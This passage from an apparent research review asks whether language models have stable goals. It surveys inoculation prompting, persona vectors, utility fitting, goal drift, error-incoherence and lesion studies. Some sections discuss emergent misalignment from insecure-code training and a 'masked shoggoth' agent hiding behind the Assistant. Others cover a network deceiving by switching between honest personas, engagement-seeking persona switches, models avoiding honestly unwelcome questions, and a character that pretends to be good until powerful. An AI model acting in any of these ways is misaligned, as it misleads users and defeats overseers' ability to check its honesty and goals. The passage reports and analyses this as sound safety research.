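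Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested such a change. They left the harmful training answers unchanged but added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each example, then tested the model without it. Adding the instruction during training nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, and showed it even without the instruction.

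The content of the instruction mattered, since describing the model as one whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code and not errors did not. In the persona account, an insecure answer to an ordinary request is strong evidence of malice, but an insecure answer given just after an instruction to be evil reveals little about the Assistant's usual character.

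One of the three datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it still caused some misalignment. This result is puzzling for any account. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in these answers. This could be right, but nothing about such tastes is obviously malicious, and the explanation came after the result.

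They also offer an explanation that doesn't need characters. Training changes a network in proportion to how badly it predicts the examples. If an instruction already makes the network likely to produce a trait, the network predicts the examples better, so training does less to make the trait general. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The technique therefore seems to work for many kinds of trait, including ones like language that have little to do with personality.

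Tan and colleagues also tested the technique with characters. They first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, using these names as the instructions. Bob's name worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit instruction, but Alice's name worked much less well against capitals. The model's associations with a character can therefore affect what it learns from training, though not reliably.

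Someone who prefers to talk about goals could say that an inoculated model has a conditional goal of causing harm only when told to be evil. Tan and colleagues did find that some prompts still brought out the misbehavior, including a short one that was about the security of the model's code and didn't ask for malice.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model expresses a persona by default from how strongly it does so on request, and tries to make unwanted personas hard to bring out even on request. The ability to play a villain is a capability in this sense. A developer might want to remove it, or to keep it for writing fiction while making sure that the Assistant doesn't act like one.

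### Adding and subtracting traits

Researchers can also change a persona without any training. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, researchers can average the activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't. They can then add a multiple of this difference to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken it.

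In 2025, Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, or invent facts. Marks and colleagues point out that both prompts and fine-tuning can move a model along these vectors. This supports their view that training, like a prompt, can change which character the network portrays.

Wang and colleagues found similar directions by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, to look for features that had become more active. The most influential one also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

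Changing this feature redirects the model's behavior, so it could be called the model's goal, but the same method also changes what look like capabilities. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors. A sarcastic character gives wrong answers on purpose, so a lower accuracy score would not show that the network had lost the facts. Similarly, a model that hallucinates more may be portraying someone who bluffs.

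The misalignment was as easy to reverse as to cause. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. If the good Assistant persona was still available in the network, a little evidence might be enough to bring it back. But the model would recover in the same way if it had a separate goal that was easy to switch, so this result doesn't favor either explanation.

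### Damage to the simulator

On a simple version of the persona account, harmful fine-tuning should change the Assistant but leave the simulator as capable as before. Costa and Vicente tested this by asking models to play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each person.

After training on insecure code, the models' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. The models also gave less consistent answers when they answered the same question repeatedly in the role of the same person. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the drop came from fine-tuning of any kind.

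The 100 people's average answers moved further apart, whereas a villain who answered every question in the same way would have made them more alike. GPT-4o also followed the questionnaire's response instructions perfectly in a neutral task, looking up numbers in a table. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters, and may also make the Assistant worse.

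If they are right, one training run can change the Assistant's apparent aims and one of the simulator's skills while general knowledge stays about the same. The evidence is strongest for training on insecure code. With other harmful datasets, the differences between the 100 people grew by only 4% to 16%, and several increases were small compared with the margin of error.

### Is there an agent behind the Assistant?

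The persona selection model is most useful for safety if the Assistant's goals are the only goals the system has. Marks and colleagues leave open whether they are, and describe a range of views. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, on which the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop doing so. It has its own goals, which could remain even after the Assistant's were corrected. At the other end is the operating system view, on which the network only runs a simulation and has no goals of its own, so correcting the Assistant's goals would be enough.

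They also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, for example, the network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters wanted it.

A network could also deceive by switching between characters that are each honest. For example, it might hide what it has learned about the 2024 Olympics by switching from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be sincere, so a researcher who checked only the characters' honesty would find nothing wrong.

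Marks and colleagues tested whether a language model shows preferences in text other than the Assistant's own words. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, then cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. In one example, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%. Across many versions, it favored the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, whereas its base model usually gave both results about 50%.

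This counts against the idea that a chatbot's network is still a neutral predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a shoggoth. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network portrays. When Marks and colleagues gave chatbots text that wasn't formatted as a conversation, the continuations usually resembled a base model's, with no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own plans.

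The Assistant seems to have a special status among the characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* notes that some post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognize their own writing, and argues that they are recognizing the Assistant. It found no such link for the other personas it tested. The view that the network portrays all characters on equal terms may therefore suit base models better than chatbots.

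Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that this account is complete or will remain accurate. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without imitating human characters, as it has in chess and Go. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, a network has more chances to learn goals that don't come from any persona.

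*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply to the post, accepts the persona model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for superintelligent systems. A model that reasons at length may propose several answers, compare them and pick one. Most of this process doesn't involve personas, but a persona can affect which answers the model proposes and which one it picks. For example, a friendly robot that wants to make coffee won't choose a plan that involves kicking a baby out of the way. The reply argues that reinforcement learning can improve this process to the point where the system faces choices unlike any in its training text. No text describes how a real, kind superintelligence behaves, so the network would have to extrapolate the Assistant's values, and it might do so differently from how people would extend their own.

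A reader replied that the change would probably be gradual. Developers could shape an assistant's motives while it is still at a human level, and those motives might persist as it improved. The reader was more worried about a character who only pretends to be good and stops once it has enough power. In that case, the Assistant's goals would stay the same as its capabilities grew, but they would have been wrong from the start.

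## Whether language models have stable goals

An Assistant's goals could be wrong from the start and still be lasting. If goals and capabilities are separate, a system's goal should stay the same when someone rewords a question, presents the same choice in a different task, or lets the system work for longer. Researchers have tested language models in all of these ways, with mixed results.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

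In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim that language models have values of their own. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only A or B. They repeated each question, presenting the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how likely each model was to choose one over the other.

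They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. They assume that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, around a mean μ and with a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

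The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, in less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence persisted when the questions were asked in seven other languages, reworded, or placed after unrelated text.

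These results show that large models don't answer such questions at random. But any consistent ranking fits a utility function, whatever produces it. A model might have learned how people usually rank outcomes, and report that ranking when someone asks. Its answers would be consistent across languages, and its activations would contain the ranking, but the ranking might have no effect on anything else it did. (Brown and Young's maze agents raised a similar problem, and a different persona would in any case have different utilities.)

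If the utilities work as goals, a model should try harder when it stands to get an outcome it ranks highly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them such outcomes and found no reliable effect.

### Answers that depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from that study. GPT-4o favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when they added a neutral midpoint.

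Perhaps GPT-4o is indifferent, and the forced choice made a trivial habit look like a ranking. Someone who has to choose between two identical cups of tea may always take the nearer one. Or perhaps training taught the model that "no preference" is the proper answer, and the forced choice revealed a bias that this answer otherwise hides. Neither version of the question shows how GPT-4o would divide a shipment of medicine between two countries, which would be a better test of what it values.

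Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and four other models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' responses by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

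Both sets of findings could be right, because Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options. Suppose a model chooses x 90% of the time when x comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, and a utility function can fit that number perfectly even though the order changes the rate by 40 percentage points. The average may fairly summarize the model's tendencies, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that depends partly on the format.

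### Better and worse versions of an outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences change sensibly when an outcome improves. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a model to write seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, a series about a parrot might run from a sick, silent bird to a healthy, talkative one. They kept 100 series that passed their checks and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that chooses an ordinary parrot over a bicycle half the time should choose a better parrot at least as often.

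They tested 16 configurations of models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the seven versions with something else, their rate of choosing the outcome never fell from one version to the next in only 59.5% of cases. The scores also didn't rise steadily with size:

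| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, but their main test is very strict. A model fails on a series if, in 20 trials, it chooses a better version even one time fewer than the version just below it. If each of the six steps in a series had an independent 8% chance of such a dip, only about 61% of the series would pass. A curve with no reversals still fitted the models' choices closely, with an average R² of 0.93.

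A model can also do well on the test by ignoring the improvements. One that always chose the parrot over the bicycle, even when the parrot was sick, would pass. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest score (80.1% with reasoning) although its average rate of choosing an outcome hardly changed between the worst version and the best. The results are therefore stronger evidence that coherence does not simply rise with size than that models have no coherent values. However, the comparison of sizes covers only three models from one family.

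### What models say and what they do

A stated preference is what someone says they would choose, and a revealed preference is what they choose when they face the decision. Researchers have repeatedly found a gap between the two in language models, but its size depends on how they measure it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) inferred revealed preferences from the choices models made in described situations. When a model could give neutral answers to abstract questions about its values, its stated values agreed much better with those choices, because this removed comparisons in which it had only a weak preference. When neutral answers were also allowed in the situations, agreement fell to zero or below for many models, because they kept choosing answers such as "Depends". Some of the gap may therefore reflect how researchers ask the questions rather than a conflict between what models say and what they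 do.

Wang and colleagues offered 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, pairs of tasks and required each model to begin the task it chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with newer models and with choices the models had to act on.

The evidence was weaker for professional tasks, such as work from finance or real estate. Some of the less capable models strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models, because preferences that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for judging behavior, but a model that stops favoring options for their position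 has not necessarily acquired more stable goals.

They also found preferences that developers probably didn't intend. Models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even if both kinds of task required the same amount of text. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model trained to be helpful and honest should have no such aversion, so its preferences between tasks can conflict with its developers' aims.

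Some similarities between models depended on the setting. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, 84% of the essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. But when the models had free time and tools such as web search, Opus 4.6 made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that researchers should measure a model's habits in particular contexts instead of assuming that it has general values. Its main example is a test question from a traveler in Thailand who can't decide between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. DeepSeek's written reasoning immediately described this as a common dilemma for tourists who want to choose ethically. Texts that discuss both options usually argue for the sanctuary, so a model can give the approved answer by completing a familiar argument.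 A model that cares about elephants should also avoid the trek when it is booking a whole vacation and nobody has mentioned ethics.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model might keep a goal in view but put little effort into it. Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

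In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Because the errors are independent, averaging four measurements halves the error.

The researchers first test how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors over many trials. They then simulate the tower task by adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulation gives 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

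Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then used its inaccurate measurements anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its abilities.

This measure assumes that a model's goals and capabilities are separate. It treats the model's ability to measure blocks as fixed and attributes any shortfall in the larger task to the model not using that ability. If a model makes little effort in both tasks, the measure counts this as low ability and gives it a score of 1.

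But the measure also partly tests the split between goals and capabilities. Models ranked by this score in roughly the same order across four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. The order should have changed from task to task if the score reflected only quirks of each task. It also differed from the models' ranking by performance, which suggests that models differ in something like drive as well as in ability. A general weakness at combining several steps could produce a similar pattern, although the models nearly always described the right approach, and the length of the text they had to process didn't explain the shortfall.

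The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly. If so, a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a stable goal other than the one the user gave it.

A language model agent can also pick up other goals from its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent while changing its environment in controlled ways. Changes that kept the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect its behavior. The first result is what we would expect from an agent with a stable goal, but the second suggests that the goal was not fully stable.

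### Goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. They tested agents that faced competing goals, or that had to pursue one goal for a while as a means to another. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and came under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others.

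Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents rely more on matching patterns as the record of their past actions grows. Suppose an agent has to make money for a year and then spend it on cutting pollution. After hundreds of profitable purchases, it might keep choosing profitable ones after the year ends, because that is how the record usually continues. The agent may only be continuing a habit, even if it looks to an observer as though it still trades well but now has the wrong goal.

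An instruction differs from a value in a reward list because it is one piece of text among many that the network processes, and later text can weaken its influence without anyone editing it. The agent's skills can also fail in long runs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a simulation in which agents ran a vending machine business, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. To attribute such a failure to goal drift, researchers would have to check whether the agent could still do each step when reminded of the goal.

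Drift was still a problem in October 2026. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as hard to detect while an agent is working, because it builds up from actions that each seem plausible, and proposes training a second agent to notice and correct it. If this works, the pair might pursue a stable goal even though the first agent alone would not.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

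Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose four models each have to set a heater to 20°C on four occasions:

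| Model | Settings (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 19, 25, 19, 25 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| D | 19, 23, 19, 23 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Model A behaves as if it were aiming for 23°C, while model B is right on average but unreliable. Model D is better than model C in both respects, but a larger share of its remaining error comes from inconsistency. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

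Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Variance accounted for more of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

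When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make models incoherent. A model may reason for longer because it is already unsure. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

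Larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This seems to be the opposite of Soares's view that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but his argument concerns goals that training leaves ambiguous, and here every training example pointed to the same target.

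Outside such a controlled setting, bias and variance don't correspond neatly to goals and capabilities. A model that always fails to carry when adding will answer 32 every time it is asked for 17 + 25. Its error is entirely bias, but the cause is a lack of skill. An agent with the fixed goal of stealing $100 might take it from a different account on each run. Model B could also be switching between two consistent personas, one that likes a cool room and one that likes a warm one.

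Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But in most of their tasks, the correct answer is also the one developers want, so a model rarely has the chance to pursue something else competently. The researchers acknowledge that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate its errors as it becomes more capable. To look for a stable goal, they would have to compare the results of an agent's attempts as well as the steps it takes. Reaching the same unintended result by a different route each time would be evidence of a goal.

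## What selective damage can show: double dissociation

Most tests of whether language models have stable goals change the prompt or the task but not the network. Researchers can also damage part of the network and see which abilities survive. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain injuries for more than a century, and psychologists have argued for decades about what such evidence proves. Their arguments also apply to attempts to show that an AI system's goals are separate from its capabilities.

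### Broca's and Wernicke's patients

People with damage to Broca's area, toward the front of the left side of the brain, typically struggle to produce speech but still understand much of what they hear. People with damage to Wernicke's area, farther back, speak fluently but make little sense, and they have trouble understanding others. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) uses these patients to explain the logic of double dissociation. If one lesion impairs function 1 and spares function 2, and another does the reverse, neurologists infer that the two damaged areas work at least partly independently.

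One patient provides a single dissociation, which is much weaker evidence than a double one. Suppose a patient understands 90% of simple sentences but can produce only 40% of them. Speech may depend on its own brain area, or it may just be harder than comprehension, so any moderate injury affects it first. Another patient who produces sentences well but understands them poorly makes the second explanation much harder to defend.

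Single dissociations also appear easily in artificial networks that have no separate parts for the two tasks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained small networks on a mixture of regular and irregular items, similar to words that follow or break spelling rules. The networks learned the regular items first and lost them last when he damaged the connections. Training on one regular item helps a network with others like it. In a network that learned to read aloud, extra training on "dint" improved its pronunciation of "tint", while extra training on "pint" made it worse. A damaged network with no component for irregular words can therefore fail in much the same way as KT, a brain-damaged patient who read every regular word correctly but only 47% of irregular ones.

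### What opposite deficits rule out

Suppose that scores on two tasks depend on a single resource, such as the amount of healthy tissue, and that having more of it never lowers either score. Then a patient with more of the resource must do at least as well on both tasks as a patient with less. If one patient does better on task 1 and the other does better on task 2, no single resource of this kind can explain their scores.

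Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, applies this argument to experiments on perception. People saw an arrow for a fraction of a second, then another arrow that partly hid the first from awareness. With certain timings, lengthening the gap between the arrows initially made the first harder to identify, but its effect on how fast people responded to the second kept growing. A single store of conscious information couldn't have driven both measures, because it would have had to shrink and grow at the same time.

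The argument requires comparing patients on the same task. It is easy to compare tasks within each patient instead, which can be misleading, as these invented scores show:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B | 20% | 40% |
| Patient C | 30% | 85% |

Patients A and C are a stronger case of double dissociation than patients A and B, because each of them outscores the other on one task. Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but A outscores B on both tasks. So A may just have more of a single resource left, if severe damage affects task 1 more than task 2. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

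Even the inference from this stronger pattern depends on the assumption that more of the resource never lowers a score. When a typist takes more care, her accuracy rises and her speed falls, although only her caution has changed. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that psychologists are not generally justified in inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Kadlec and van Rooij explain that Dunn and Kirsner identified a pattern stronger than a double dissociation, the reversed association, which is enough to infer at least two processes.

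A reversed association needs a third condition. Suppose the typist sleeps well and becomes both faster and more accurate. If speed always falls with caution and accuracy always rises with it, a change in caution can only move them in opposite directions, so something else must have changed. This shows that at least two quantities affect her typing, but not that her brain has separate modules for speed and accuracy.

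### A reading network without word modules

Two patients with reading problems, CAV and PW, seemed to show that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one type of word, so a single resource can't explain the difference.

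Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced these opposite deficits in a network without such modules. Plaut and Shallice had built the network to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of ten units in between. Ten further "clean-up" units formed a loop with the meaning units and pushed a rough meaning toward the nearest one the network had learned. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning than concrete ones, but both types used the same units and connections.

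The network lost mainly abstract words when Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, and mainly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more features, which let them make better use of the loop through the clean-up units and depend less on the direct route from the letters. If damage blurs the signal from the letters, a concrete word may still activate enough features for the loop to fill in the rest, whereas an abstract word may activate too few. Concrete words suffer more when the loop is damaged because they rely on it more.

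A simplified calculation shows how this can happen when both types of word use both parts. Let a be the share of the direct route that is intact and b the share of the loop. Suppose that

abstract score = 0.7a + 0.3b, and concrete score = 0.3a + 0.7b.

Destroying half of the direct route lowers the abstract score to 0.65 and the concrete score to 0.85. Destroying half of the loop instead swaps the two scores. This is a double dissociation, even though each part is used for both types of word.

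Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules". They do different jobs, so the double dissociation correctly shows that reading depends on more than one thing, but it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tasks. Farah and McClelland built a similar network in 1991 to explain why some patients lose their knowledge of animals and others lose that of man-made objects. The network stored what things look like separately from what they are for, and its knowledge of animals depended more on appearance. Asakawa and Kyoya (2013), in *Hopfield neural network model for explaining double dissociation in semantic memory impairment*, object that the result was obvious from this design and needed no simulation. That may be so, but a neurologist who sees only the patients doesn't know the design. Similarly, damage to a game-playing agent's color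 vision might stop it from collecting coins but not gems, because it relied more on color vision for coins.

### Large networks and lucky lesions

Tim Shallice, who helped build the reading network, had defended a cautious version of the inference in 1988. According to Bullinaria, he listed several kinds of system that could produce double dissociations without modules, such as systems with overlapping processing regions, and he excluded resource artefacts. Some early networks seemed to show double dissociations, but they were so small that a single unit could act as a module. Shallice concluded that nobody had obtained a strong double dissociation from two lesions in a properly distributed network, one that spreads each task over many units.

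He also drew a weaker conclusion from double dissociation than many critics of the inference assumed. Ramminger and colleagues explain that he rejected a strict definition of modules as innate and having little access to information elsewhere in the system. He required only that two subsystems work on partly different principles and that one could still function, perhaps less well, without the other.

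Later experiments mostly supported Shallice's claim about distributed networks. Bullinaria and Chater found in 1995 that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as they enlarged their networks. With 30 units in the middle layer, many single connections contributed more to an output than all the connections combined, because others partly canceled them out. Removing one such connection could reverse the network's answer. With 100 units, this was rare. Bullinaria eventually found an exception. He spread damage across a fully distributed network and produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

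Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. In Plaut's network, lesions of the same size in the same place had different effects depending on which connections he happened to remove, and random damage in either place could produce either deficit. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that these were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages 1,000 copies of a network at random, and the gap between each copy's scores on two tasks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score more than 20 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the second. Anyone who picked one copy from each group would seem to have found a double dissociation.

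Schmidt's argument is about average results over many trials, so it doesn't apply to pairs selected in this way. Neurologists are especially prone to this problem because they study the patients they happen to meet, and striking cases are more likely to become famous. Researchers studying artificial networks can avoid it by damaging many copies and reporting all the results.

Deficits can also depend on the situation. Ramminger and colleagues cite patients who can't produce a word when asked to name something but can say it when scolding someone. Chater concludes that double dissociation, as a general principle, can't reliably uncover the structure of a mind, and that researchers should judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence. This seems right. A double dissociation is good evidence against a single shared resource, but further experiments are needed to find out what the parts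 do.

### Damage to language models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a division between formal and functional language tasks that some neuroscientists believe exists in the human brain. Formal tasks involve getting the language itself right, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". Functional tasks use language for another purpose, such as reasoning or recalling facts. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, Hanna and colleagues searched five models for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that still does the task when researchers disrupt everything outside it.

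Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so low overlap alone doesn't show that formal and functional abilities are separate systems. Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks and found that circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, formal or functional. Whether the two kinds of ability look separate therefore depends on whether researchers compare where the circuits are or what they can do. Someone who found that a model's goals and skills used different connections would also need to compare its skills with each other, because two skills might overlap just as little.

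Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five language models with about a billion weights each. Such models contain attention components, which carry information between positions in a text, and feed-forward components, which process each position separately. The researchers zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer. They then had another language model check the outputs for 21 symptoms that clinicians look for in people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

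Damage to feed-forward components made the text vaguer, more repetitive and more likely to wander off topic, while damage to attention components did relatively more harm to fluency and to the form of words. Overall severity doesn't explain the difference, because the models showed at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. But the difference is one of degree, like the one in Plaut's network. The two patterns were only about 3.7 percentage points apart on a measure that combines all the symptoms, or about 8 points when the researchers disabled a component completely.

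The damaged models' symptoms also differed from those of human patients in kind and frequency. Roll and colleagues infer that human aphasias depend on how the brain happens to be organized and aren't an inevitable result of disrupting language. Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with seven billion weights, disabling part of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

Some models have more obvious candidates for modules. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which had 64 experts in each of 16 layers and used eight per layer at a time, with a similar dense model, which uses its whole network for every piece of text.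 Wang and colleagues trained copies of both models to imitate transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, found the units that contributed most to each imitation, and damaged those units in the original models.

Wang and colleagues scored the damaged models on a clinical test that runs from 0 to 100. In the dense model, the two kinds of damage soon led to similar scores. In the mixture-of-experts model, damage to the units linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster, and the gap was widest when the researchers damaged 2% of the experts (about 20). They conclude that abilities are easier to separate in the mixture-of-experts model.

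A gap in one overall score can't show a double dissociation, because one lesion may simply have been more severe. The better evidence comes from grammar tests. In the mixture-of-experts model, the units linked to each type of aphasia mattered for particular kinds of grammar, and the pattern differed between the two types. In the dense model, the two sets of units had similar, more diffuse effects. Sample outputs also partly matched the human types of aphasia. When asked "How are you today?", the mixture-of-experts model with damage linked to Broca's aphasia answered only "Yes".

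### Harmful answers and refusals

These studies separate one language skill from another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to separating goals from capabilities. They estimated how much each weight contributed to a model's harmful answers, excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining weights that contributed most to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

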